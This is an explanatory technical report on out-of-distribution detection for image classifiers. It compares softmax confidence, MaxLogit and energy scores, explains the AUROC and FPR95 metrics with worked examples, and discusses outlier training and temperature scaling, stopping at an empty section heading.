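# Out-of-distribution detection in image classifiers, and whether its scores transfer to other data

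## What an out-of-distribution detector decides and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a classifier's training data, so that the classifier's answer can be withheld. An image classifier has a fixed list of classes and returns one of them for every image. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, birds, dogs and trucks, has no class for house numbers and none for "something else". Given a photograph of a house number, it returns whichever of its ten classes gets the largest value, such as truck or ship. Training and testing both proceed as if no other classes existed, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls the closed-set assumption.

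An out-of-distribution detector computes a score for each input and uses it to decide whether to accept the classifier's answer or send the input elsewhere, for instance to a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies, and the more serious one of a driving system that encounters a scene unlike anything in its training data.

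### From an image to a decision

The house-number photograph enters the network as an array of pixel values. Each layer transforms the output of the layer before it, and the vector of activations just before the last layer holds what researchers call the features of the image, or its embedding. The last layer forms weighted sums of these features and outputs one unnormalised number per class, the logit, written f_i for class i of K. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. A final function, the softmax, converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

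p_i = exp(f_i) / [exp(f_1) + ... + exp(f_K)]

Suppose the classifier gives the house number a logit of 4 for truck, 1 for airplane and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and eight ones, for a total of 65.3, so the softmax probability of truck is 54.6/65.3, or 84%. The probabilities of the ten known classes always sum to 100%, whatever the picture shows.

The detector adds a score s(x), calculated for each input x, and a threshold λ. It accepts the input if s(x) is at least λ and rejects it otherwise. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. With this score and a threshold of 0.9, the detector rejects the photograph of the house number above, but with a threshold of 0.8 it accepts the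 photograph as a truck. Other scores are calculated directly from the logits, as the energy score is, or from the features. A detector is called post-hoc if it leaves the network's weights unchanged, so an accepted image keeps the class it would have had without the detector.

In this report, a higher score always means that an input looks more like the training data. Papers don't all follow this convention. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, defines the score the opposite way, as a measure of "OOD-ness", so inputs with high scores are rejected. Anyone copying a formula from a paper therefore has to check its sign first.

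### What counts as out of distribution

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the classifier's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. Distributions can differ in more than one way. Under semantic shift the classes change, as when a classifier trained on ten classes receives an image of a house number, which belongs to none of them. Under covariate shift the classes stay the same but the images look different. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a network trained on photographs of dogs that then receives drawings of dogs.

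Researchers disagree about whether a detector should reject the drawing. Zhang and colleagues count covariate-shifted images as ID because, they argue, a blurry dog is still a dog and a good classifier should label it correctly. Valdenegro-Toro counts dogs that look very different from the training images, such as missing breeds, as OOD. Yang and colleagues take the first view for most purposes, but not for high-risk uses such as medical image classification, where a model may need to refuse anything that departs from its training data. The choice of definition depends on the use and comes before the choice of score, because it determines whether a detector that rejects every drawn dog has succeeded or failed. Most benchmarks test semantic shift.

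OOD inputs also vary in how closely they resemble the ID data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a photograph of a bottle is near-OOD because it shows a single everyday object, much as the training images do. A photograph of a house number is far-OOD because its content and low-level image statistics are both different. This division by content becomes ambiguous for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with a thousand classes, so Zhang and colleagues instead sort the OOD collections by how difficult they are for existing detectors to detect.

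Several related tasks use similar scores. Misclassification detection looks for errors on known classes, such as a dog labelled as a cat. Open-set recognition, like OOD detection, looks for unknown classes, but its tests usually hold out some classes of one dataset, whereas OOD tests bring in other datasets. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) found that methods good at one tend to be good at the other. Anomaly detection treats all normal data as a single group and does not have to tell its classes apart.

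### Measuring a detector: AUROC and FPR95

To test a detector, researchers compute its scores for a set of ID images and a set of OOD images and measure how well the scores separate the two sets. With ID as the positive class, a true positive is an ID input that the detector accepts, and a false positive is an OOD input that it accepts.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so an uninformative score gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, measures performance at a single threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts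 when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

Both are easy to work out by hand. Suppose 20 ID images have these scores:

0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.87, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.79, 0.75, 0.70, 0.62, 0.45

Five OOD images score 0.89, 0.77, 0.58, 0.50 and 0.31. The AUROC is based on how many ID images score above each OOD image (a tie would count as one half). FPR95 uses the threshold that accepts 19 of the 20 ID images, which is 0.62 here.

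| OOD score | ID images scoring higher | Decision at threshold 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 10 | accepted (false positive) |
| 0.77 | 16 | accepted (false positive) |
| 0.58 | 19 | rejected |
| 0.50 | 19 | rejected |
| 0.31 | 20 | rejected |

Pairing each of the 20 ID images with each of the five OOD images gives 100 pairs. The detector ranks the ID image as more in-distribution in 84 of them, so the AUROC is 84%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images, it also accepts two of the five OOD images, so the FPR95 is 40%.

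FPR95 depends on the few lowest-scoring ID images. If the ID score of 0.62 were 0.48 instead, the threshold would have to drop to 0.48 and four of the five OOD images would pass. FPR95 would double to 80%, while the AUROC would fall only to 82%. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC and a poor FPR95. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested MSP on a CIFAR-10 network against crops from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes. The AUROC was 95.3%, but 34.7% of the OOD images passed at the 95% threshold.

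Published FPR95 figures are not always comparable, because papers disagree about which class is positive. Liang and colleagues count ID as positive, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Zhang and colleagues count OOD as positive, as does *MorphSNN* (2026), so FPR95 there means the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example above, the detector would have to catch all five OOD images to reach at least 95%. This requires a threshold above 0.89, which rejects 10 of the 20 ID images and gives an FPR95 of 50% instead of 40%. The AUROC is the same under both conventions. It also does not depend on how common OOD inputs are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that this makes it less suitable when one group greatly outnumbers the other.

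### Why high confidence is weak evidence

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of a ReLU classifier, a very common type of network, rises as inputs become less like the training data. A ReLU network uses an activation function that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

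If we multiply an input by a larger and larger factor, it eventually stays inside a single region. There each logit changes at its own constant rate as the factor grows, so the logit with the highest rate exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit. The softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so the largest probability tends to 100%. In the earlier example, doubling all ten logits raises the probability of truck from 84% to 99.5%. The result holds for almost every starting input, under the mild condition that no two classes share the same linear coefficients in a region. Dividing the logits by a fixed number does not stop the largest probability from approaching 100%, because the gaps still grow without limit.

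The theorem needs inputs of unlimited size, and pixel values have a maximum, so it does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which they scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 network gave it 99.9% confidence, then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. In 99.9% of cases, the confidence was still above 95%.

Results on real photographs matter more in practice, since a deployed classifier is unlikely to receive much rescaled noise. The CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80.0% on house numbers. With confidence as the score, the AUROC was 85.0% and the FPR95 was 78.3%, meaning that a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78.3% of the house numbers. Against CIFAR-100, a near-OOD collection of other everyday objects, the AUROC was 85.6%. By AUROC, the far-OOD house numbers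 were therefore no easier for this network to detect than the near-OOD images, although Valdenegro-Toro describes far-OOD inputs as very easy to detect.

Hein and colleagues then retrained the network to give low confidence on noise images and images close to them. This raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers as OOD to 98.1%, but the AUROC for CIFAR-100 stayed at 85.2%.

Confidence can still be a useful score when it is wrong as a probability, because a detector only needs to rank inputs correctly. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its mean confidence was 91%, which makes no sense as a probability of being correct. But real digits tended to score even higher, and MSP separated the two with an AUROC of 90%.

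*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection. A classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits, and it can be certain of a label even when the input is OOD. A network trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane has features that distinguish cats from dogs. An ordinary ID image may also be ambiguous and get a low score.

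Scores built on features have a related weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network only on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A score based on distances between features reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance, because nothing in training had required the network to tell cats from dogs. They conclude that the whole approach is "fundamentally flawed", but acknowledge that MSP remains highly competitive on current benchmarks. Their objection means that a score is not guaranteed to work, but it can still work well when the OOD images happen to lack the features the classifier relies on. Only a test on the data in question can establish whether it does.

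### Using a score away from its benchmark

There is also a mathematical reason to expect a score to work less well when the data change. The best possible score for separating two distributions is the ratio of their densities, here p_ID(x)/p_OOD(x), because no other score accepts fewer OOD inputs at the same ID acceptance rate (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*). This ratio depends on the OOD data as much as on the ID data, and someone installing a detector seldom knows what the OOD data will be. A fixed formula such as MSP approximates the ratio, and may do so well for some pairs of distributions and badly for others.

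In tests by Liang and colleagues, MSP did much worse when the network was trained on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10, with the same architecture and the same OOD images. FPR95 rose from 34.7% to 67.8% on the Tiny ImageNet crops and from 12.3% to 95.4% on random Gaussian noise.

A buyer comparing detectors might accept lower performance everywhere as long as the best detector stayed the best. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 by how well they did on near-OOD images and on far-OOD images. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.92, but the ID data was the same for both. Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods across several ID datasets and found that none was always best.

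Deploying a detector usually means changing the ID data, and often the data type and the network. Someone picks a score because it did well on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, then applies it to bird photographs, tissue slides, text or the predicted properties of a material. The question is whether the score still separates ID from OOD inputs there and still beats the alternatives it beat on the benchmark.

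## Scoring an input from the classifier's outputs: softmax confidence and energy

Maximum softmax probability, MaxLogit and the energy score use only the K logits, which the classifier already computes. They need no training data and no second pass through the network. They differ mainly in whether the score depends on how high the logits are in absolute terms or only on the gaps between them.

### Three formulas

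Written in terms of the logits, Hendrycks and Gimpel's MSP baseline is:

MSP(x) = exp(max_i f_i) / [exp(f_1) + ... + exp(f_K)]

MaxLogit leaves out the softmax and takes the largest logit itself:

MaxLogit(x) = max_i f_i

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, trace MaxLogit to a problem with large label sets. When many classes look alike, a classifier can spread its probability for an ID photograph over several of them, which lowers the MSP. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives a photograph of a terrier a logit of 10 for each of three terrier breeds and 0 for every other class. It gives an OOD image a logit of 6 for one class and −2 for all the others. MSP wrongly scores the OOD image higher, at 75% against 33% for the terrier, while MaxLogit correctly scores the terrier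 higher, at 10 against 6. In the original MaxLogit experiments, it beat MSP by more than 10 points of AUROC in some large-scale tests but made little difference on CIFAR-10.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that combines all the logits:

S(x) = T log[exp(f_1/T) + ... + exp(f_K/T)]

Physicists call the negative of this quantity the Helmholtz free energy, which gives the score its name. Liu and colleagues write E(x) = −S(x), so in their paper a low energy marks an ID input. At a temperature T of 1, the setting they recommend, the score is the natural logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. The house number in the earlier example has logits of 4 for truck, 1 for airplane and 0 for the other eight classes, so the exponentials add up to 65.3. Its energy score is log 65.3, or 4.18, while its MaxLogit is 4 and its MSP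 is 84%.

The energy score is a smoothed version of MaxLogit. At T = 1 it always exceeds the largest logit, by at most log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000. When one logit is much larger than the rest, the two scores are almost equal.

### What the softmax removes

Taking the logarithm of MSP shows how the three scores are related at T = 1:

log MSP(x) = max_i f_i − log[exp(f_1) + ... + exp(f_K)] = MaxLogit(x) − S(x)

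For the house number, 4 − 4.18 = −0.18, and exp(−0.18) is 0.84, as before. Liu and colleagues argue that this subtraction makes MSP a poor detector. MaxLogit and the energy score both tend to be higher for ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the evidence. A user of a service that returns only class probabilities can therefore compute MSP but neither of the other scores.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference by giving a CIFAR-10 network one image from CIFAR-10 and one from SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. The MSPs were nearly equal, at 1.0 for the CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for the house number, but the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Since −log 0.99 is about 0.01, the identity implies that the largest logit was about 7.10 for the house number and almost exactly 11.19 for the CIFAR-10 image.

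MSP also puts this pair in the right order, so the wider gap does not in itself make energy the better detector. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that two scores have the same AUROC on every pair of distributions if and only if one is a strictly increasing function of the other, in which case they also have the same FPR95. Energy can therefore do better than MSP only by ordering inputs differently.

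A small example with three classes shows that it does order them differently:

| Logits | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1 | 99.95% | 10 | 10.0 |
| 5, −3, −4 | 99.95% | 5 | 5.0 |

The second row is the first with 5 subtracted from every logit. The gaps between logits are the same, so the softmax probabilities are the same and MSP gives both inputs the same score. Energy ranks the first input as more in-distribution. The accuracy of that ranking depends on ID inputs having higher logits, which doesn't follow from the formula.

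### Does energy track the density of inputs?

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical argument for the energy score. They describe energy as "provably aligned with the density of inputs", so a low score would mean that the training distribution rarely produces such an input.

The argument goes back to Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, who showed that the logits of any classifier can define a joint density over inputs and labels:

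p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. Summing over the labels and taking the logarithm gives log p(x) = S(x) − log Z. Z is the same for every input once the weights are fixed, so ranking inputs by energy score is the same as ranking them by this p(x).

The algebra is correct, but p(x) here is a density that the formula assigns to inputs. For the score to work as described, it would have to resemble the density of the training images, and only training could bring that about. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which for an image with correct label y is

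loss = −log p_y = S(x) − f_y(x)

Adding an amount c(x) to every logit of the image raises both terms by c(x), so the loss, the prediction and all the probabilities stay the same. But the energy score also rises by c(x), which can differ between images, so the loss does not determine the score that the detector uses.

In an extreme case, we can subtract each image's energy score from its logits, which leaves the logarithms of the class probabilities. The modified network classifies every image as before and has the same loss, but its energy score is zero for every input, so the score's AUROC is 50%. This can happen by accident, because some classifiers end in a "log-softmax" layer that performs this subtraction. An energy detector for such a classifier has to use the logits from before that layer.

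Several researchers have published versions of this objection. Grathwohl and colleagues themselves noted that shifting the logits leaves an ordinary classifier unchanged but alters log p(x), so they added a training term that fits log p(x) explicitly, using images sampled from the model. Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, write that energy from unconstrained logits does not necessarily reflect the log-likelihood. Li is also the last author of the 2020 energy paper. Marín (2026), in *ZeroPoint*, makes the same point about models that choose among text options, writing that a threshold on the free energy relies on "regularities that training happens to produce".

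Liu and colleagues had made an argument about training that is a partial reply. Each step of gradient descent raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. Because the largest logit dominates the energy score, training should on the whole raise the scores of ID images. The argument describes only a tendency, and it does not establish what happens to the scores of OOD images.

There is some mathematical support for such a tendency. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) considers networks whose logits are weighted sums of the features, with one weight vector per class. The gradients of the cross-entropy loss with respect to these vectors sum to zero over the classes, so in exact arithmetic training doesn't change the average weight vector. An image's average logit depends on this vector and the image's features, so if the vector starts small, the average logit should vary little between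 images. Energy would then mostly measure sharpness, or how far the largest logit is above the average. The loss would still permit arbitrary shifts, but ordinary training would produce few of them. This safeguard is only approximate, because the cancellation can be broken by rounding errors or by optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient separately.

Other explanations for why energy works do not involve density. Wang and colleagues attribute the success of energy and MaxLogit to the length of the feature vector, which was greater for ID than OOD images in their plots. Longer feature vectors produce larger logits. They class MSP as insensitive to this length, but strictly speaking MSP responds to it too, because scaling up the features widens the gaps between logits. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point out that in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correct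 class's logit is consistently far above the rest, so both scores act as measures of margin.

It is also doubtful that a true density would make a better score. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that ranking images by their ID density is equivalent to using the best possible discriminator between ID images and uniform noise. The optimal score is the ratio p_ID(x)/p_OOD(x), so density alone is the right score only if the OOD inputs are uniform noise, which real ones seldom are.

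Grathwohl and colleagues tested how well several densities separate CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. Glow, a generative model that computes densities exactly, had an AUROC of only 5% because it almost always assigned a higher density to the house numbers. Their own network, trained to model density as well as to classify, reached 67% with its density as the score and 89% with its MSP. Liu and colleagues report 91% on the same pair of datasets for the energy score of an ordinary classifier. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but the energy score did better than the density from Grathwohl and colleagues' network, even though the ordinary classifier was not trained to model density.

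Burapacheep and Li repair the theoretical link between energy and density by training a network whose feature vectors and class vectors all have length one. If the features of each class follow a particular bell-shaped distribution on the sphere and all classes are equally common, the energy formula equals the log density of the features up to scale and a constant. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 network, their score had an average AUROC of 96.8% on far-OOD collections, against 89.9% for ordinary energy. The comparison changes both the training and the score, so it does not isolate the benefit of the density interpretation. Training still maximises only the probability of the correct class, so it does not ensure that the features follow the assumed distribution.

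Some classes have higher logits than others on all ID data, which raises the energy of any input that resembles them. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting each class's average ID logit before computing the energy. This removes constant differences between classes but not a shift c(x) that varies with the input.

The density argument therefore gives little reason to expect the energy score to work on a new network or a new kind of data, so the case for using it has to rest on experiments.

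### The 2020 results

Liu and colleagues trained WideResNets, a type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They tested each against six OOD collections. For the CIFAR networks these were SVHN, the Textures collection of surface patterns, and four sets of scene photographs: Places365, iSUN and two versions of LSUN, one cropped and one resized. The results for the CIFAR-10 network, in percent, were:

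| OOD collection | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28 | 52.79 | 88.50 | 85.22 |
| SVHN | 48.49 | 35.59 | 91.89 | 90.96 |
| Places365 | 59.48 | 40.14 | 88.20 | 89.89 |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.80 | 8.26 | 95.65 | 98.35 |
| LSUN, resized | 52.15 | 27.58 | 91.37 | 94.24 |
| iSUN | 56.03 | 33.68 | 89.83 | 92.62 |
| Average | 51.04 | 33.01 | 90.90 | 91.88 |

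The abstract reports that energy lowered the average FPR95 by 18 points, but energy raised the average AUROC by only one point. On Textures and SVHN, energy had a better FPR95 than MSP but a worse AUROC, so it must have done worse at some other thresholds. The FPR95 column therefore doesn't show which score is better for a user who wants to accept, say, 80% of ID images.

Energy's advantage over MSP was smaller with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, where it reduced the average FPR95 from 80.41% to 73.60%. Most of this reduction came from the cropped LSUN images, where FPR95 fell from 66.54% to 35.32%. The average drop on the other five OOD collections was about two percentage points, and energy did slightly worse than MSP on one of them, SVHN. With SVHN as the ID data, energy reduced the average FPR95 from 22.52% to 13.83%.

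Mahalanobis distance, a score calculated from the network's features, had an FPR95 of 54.04% on CIFAR-100, far lower than energy's. On CIFAR-10 its FPR95 was 37.08%, higher than energy's 33.01%. The network design and the OOD collections were the same in both cases, so changing the ID data was enough to change which score did better. Energy had the practical advantage of requiring no tuning.

### Training with outlier images

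Developers can also train the network on examples of images it should reject. These outliers show none of the known classes and need no labels. They stand in for whatever OOD inputs the network will receive later.

Outlier Exposure, a method by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, trains the network to give outliers equal probability for every class. Bitterwolf and colleagues write the loss as the usual cross-entropy on ID images plus, for each outlier, a weight λ times

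−(1/K) [log p_1 + ... + log p_K]

This term is smallest when the classifier assigns each class a probability of 1/K, so with ten classes an outlier ideally has an MSP of 10%. The detector then uses MSP as before.

Liu and colleagues train the energy directly. To the cross-entropy they add 0.1 times the average of these two penalties, the first over ID images and the second over outliers:

max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² and max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

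An ID image is penalized when its energy is above the margin m_in, and an outlier is penalized when its energy is below m_out. To separate the two groups, m_in has to be lower than m_out. The paper's main text swaps the candidate values, listing −3, −5 and −7 for m_in and −15 to −27 for m_out. With those values, neither an ID image nor an outlier would be penalized for an energy of −10. The appendix has the correct order, giving the best settings as −23 for m_in on CIFAR-10, −27 for m_in on CIFAR-100, and −5 for m_out on both. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) also uses a lower margin for ID images, with −25 for ID images and −7 for outliers.

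With the CIFAR-10 margins, the example ID image has an energy of −11.19, which is 11.81 above m_in, so its penalty is 139.5. The house number with an energy of −7.11 is 2.11 below m_out, so its penalty would be 4.5 if it were an outlier in training. Training would push the energy scores of such images towards 23 and 5 respectively.

Unlike cross-entropy, this loss changes when a shift c(x) moves the energy past a margin, so the level of the logits is now part of what the network learns. Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what the best possible network would learn from it. With the CIFAR-10 margins, its energy score would be

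S(x) = 5 + 18 P(ID | x)

where P(ID | x) is the probability that the input comes from the ID images rather than from the training outliers. Energy training is thus a way of building a discriminator between those two sets, and its success on other data depends on how well the outliers represent them. Under Outlier Exposure, the optimal MSP also depends on how certain the classifier is of the class.

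Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their networks for ten epochs (passes through the training data), which took about six minutes on a single GPU. Average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 fell to 8.53% with Outlier Exposure and 3.32% with the energy loss. On CIFAR-100 it was 58.10% and 47.55%, respectively. Classification error barely changed. These results come from one training run per setting.

For outliers they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, without the images that also appear in CIFAR. The collection's creators have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive images. When Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the comparison with outliers from OpenImages, another large photograph collection, the advantage of the energy loss disappeared. The table gives FPR95 in percent. The averages cover seven test collections for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100, including two kinds of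 artificial noise.

| ID data | OOD data | MSP, no outliers | Outlier Exposure | Energy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average | 53.01 | 15.20 | 18.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 60.43 | 54.05 | 65.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | Average | 67.57 | 35.03 | 35.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.55 | 84.64 | 92.76 |

Training with outliers greatly improved average detection, but on near-OOD images it helped little or made detection worse. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, a detector trained with the energy loss accepted 92.76% of CIFAR-10 images as ID, compared with 80.55% for MSP on a network trained without outliers. A detector can therefore have a low average error rate and still fail on the inputs that most resemble the training data.

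Wang and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure also performed poorly on larger datasets. They attribute much of its earlier success to overlap between the training outliers and the OOD test images, and report that outliers covering the range of possible shifts are hard to find for a large dataset.

Many users cannot use the method. It requires access to the weights, which excludes anyone who has received a finished network and cannot retrain it. It also requires suitable images. Wu and colleagues note that medical and industrial images look very different from those in public photograph collections, and that good external datasets are scarce. Collected outliers often include ID images, which someone has to filter out.

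Instead of collecting outliers, Wu and colleagues make them by rotating, blurring, cutting up or otherwise transforming the ID images. Their loss compares the energies of original and altered images instead of using fixed margins, because the constant Z changes while the network trains. On CIFAR-10, this raised average AUROC from 89.83%, for MSP on the original network, to 96.30%. On CIFAR-100, it raised the average from 78.60% to 88.03%, but near-OOD images were again a weakness, with AUROC against CIFAR-10 images falling from 78.47% to 75.22%.

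Marín's experiments with text suggest that the training examples matter more than the form of the score. Marín's model gives the answer "none of these" a fixed energy of zero, so the energies can't all be shifted together. But most of the improvement came from including training cases in which no option was correct. A model with a learned rejection class, trained on the same data, made correct decisions just as often.

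### Standing in recent benchmarks

Later comparisons have confirmed only part of the 2020 result. The AUROC figures below for the two CIFAR datasets come from Wu and colleagues, who used a ResNet-18 and both near-OOD and far-OOD collections. The ImageNet figures come from Burapacheep and Li, who used a ResNet-50.

| ID data | OOD data | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average of six | 89.83 | 89.90 | 90.00 |
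| CIFAR-100 | Average of six | 78.60 | 80.14 | 80.15 |
| ImageNet | Average of three far-OOD sets | 85.25 | – | 89.92 |
| ImageNet | NINCO (near-OOD) | 79.95 | – | 79.70 |

MaxLogit and energy perform almost identically on the CIFAR datasets, as expected from their formulas when one logit usually dominates. They barely outperform MSP on CIFAR-10 but have a larger advantage on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, energy outperforms MSP by nearly five points at detecting far-OOD images but does no better on near-OOD images.

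However, Wu and colleagues report an average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 of 37.21% for MSP and 48.24% for energy, the reverse of the 2020 order. The order is also reversed on SVHN, Textures and Places365, which both studies use, so the choice of OOD datasets cannot fully explain the difference. The network and its training also differ between the studies. The metric may differ too. Wu and colleagues' definition of FPR95 does not specify which group is positive, but they follow the test design of OpenOOD, which counts OOD inputs as positive. If they use that convention, their figures are not comparable with those from 2020.

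Better scores than either are available. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a detector based on distances to the nearest training features reached an average AUROC of 92.19% on CIFAR-10. In tests by Burapacheep and Li, ASH, a method that removes many of a network's activations before scoring, reached 94.54% on the far-OOD ImageNet sets. Wang and colleagues, however, found that MaxLogit and energy were the strongest overall among the post-hoc scores they compared on small datasets, and that MaxLogit still looked promising on large ones.

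The comparison by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier helps explain why such rankings disagree. They tested more than twenty scores on two types of network, a convolutional VGG-13 and a vision transformer, with four ID datasets. They measured how many errors remained among the inputs that a detector accepted. For each condition, they used statistical tests to identify a leading group of scores whose results were indistinguishable.

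On the convolutional network, energy and MaxLogit were consistently in the leading group for near-OOD images. Scores based on features and class boundaries led for more distant OOD images, especially when there were many classes. On the transformer, the main scores in the leading groups were a gradient-based score and one that measures how well the features can be reconstructed from a compressed version. Probability-based scores, including MSP, were best on both networks at finding errors on known classes. Those errors depend on how the known classes compare with each other, and MSP keeps the gaps between logits, which reflect that comparison.

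## Setting the temperature and perturbing the input

The softmax and the energy score both contain a temperature T, a positive number that divides every logit before the exponentials are taken. The examples so far have used T = 1. Changing T never changes the predicted class, because dividing all of an image's logits by the same positive number preserves their order. But it can change how a score ranks images, and a detector depends entirely on that ranking.

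### Two reasons to change the temperature

The older and more common reason for setting a temperature is calibration, which means making a classifier's probabilities match its accuracy. Suppose a network has an average confidence of 95% on held-out ID images but classifies only 90% correctly. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence by narrowing the gaps between logits. In the method from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017), the developer chooses the T at which the probabilities best fit the correct labels, without using any OOD images. This T is usually a modest number such as 1.5 or 2.

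Liang and colleagues raise the temperature for a different reason, to separate ID from OOD images. Their detector, ODIN, usually sets T to 1,000 and also makes a small change to the image before scoring it. At that temperature the outputs are no longer meaningful as probabilities. The house number in the earlier example had an MSP of 84% at T = 1, but at T = 1,000 its MSP is 10.035%, barely above the 10% that each class would get if all the logits were equal. ODIN can still separate the two groups if these tiny differences rank ID images above OOD images.

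### What a high temperature does to MSP

Consider two inputs to a classifier with three classes:

| Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 2 | MSP at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 0 | 73.0% | 60.4% | 33.41% |
| 3, 1, 1 | 78.7% | 57.6% | 33.38% |

The second input looks more in-distribution at T = 1, and the first does at T = 1,000. The order reverses at about T = 1.5, so even a T chosen for calibration can change a detector's ranking.

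To see what determines the order at high temperatures, we can divide the top and bottom of the softmax by the largest exponential:

MSP = 1 / [exp(−(f_max − f_1)/T) + ... + exp(−(f_max − f_K)/T)]

When T is much larger than the gaps between logits, every exponent is close to zero, and exp(z) is approximately 1 + z. Writing f_mean for the average logit, this gives

MSP ≈ (1/K) [1 + (f_max − f_mean)/T]

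K and T are the same for every input, so the ranking depends only on f_max − f_mean, which is how far the largest logit is above the average. This difference is 2.33 for the first input and 1.33 for the second.

At low temperatures MSP depends mainly on the closest competitor. The first input gets a low MSP at T = 1 because its second logit, 5, is close to its largest, and its very low third logit earns it almost no credit. As T approaches zero, only the gap between the two largest logits matters. (With two classes there is only one gap, so no temperature can change the ranking.)

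A high temperature also corrects the ranking in the earlier terrier example, where MSP at T = 1 scored a photograph of a terrier below an OOD image. The largest logit exceeds the image's average logit by 9.97 for the terrier and 7.99 for the OOD image, so the terrier scores higher at a high temperature.

Liang and colleagues explain the benefit by keeping one more term of the expansion. They define U1 as the average gap between the largest logit and each of the others, and U2 as the average of the squares of those gaps. At high temperatures MSP increases with

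U1 − U2/(2T)

U1 is the distance above the average multiplied by K/(K − 1), so both rank inputs the same way. U2 equals the square of U1 plus the variance of the gaps, so for a given U1 it increases with the variance of the other logits. For the two inputs above, U1 is 3.5 and U2 is 18.5 for the first, and U1 is 2 and U2 is 4 for the second.

In a network trained on CIFAR-10, ID images tended to have a higher U1 than OOD images, and a higher U2 than OOD images with the same U1. A photograph of a dog, for example, had a fairly high logit for cat and a much lower one for truck, while for an OOD image the logits below the largest were closer together. A higher U2 lowers the score, which penalizes ID images, but raising T reduces this penalty. Once the penalty is negligible, raising T further doesn't help. Liang and colleagues prove that the detection error approaches a constant as T grows, and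 in their experiments it changed little above T = 100.

The algebra holds for any classifier, but the benefit depends on how ID and OOD logits differ. At T = 1,000 with ten classes, a one-unit difference in f_max − f_mean changes the MSP by only 0.0001, so low-precision arithmetic can distort the ranking. Someone who wants only the effect of a high temperature can avoid this problem by computing f_max − f_mean directly.

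### What a high temperature does to energy

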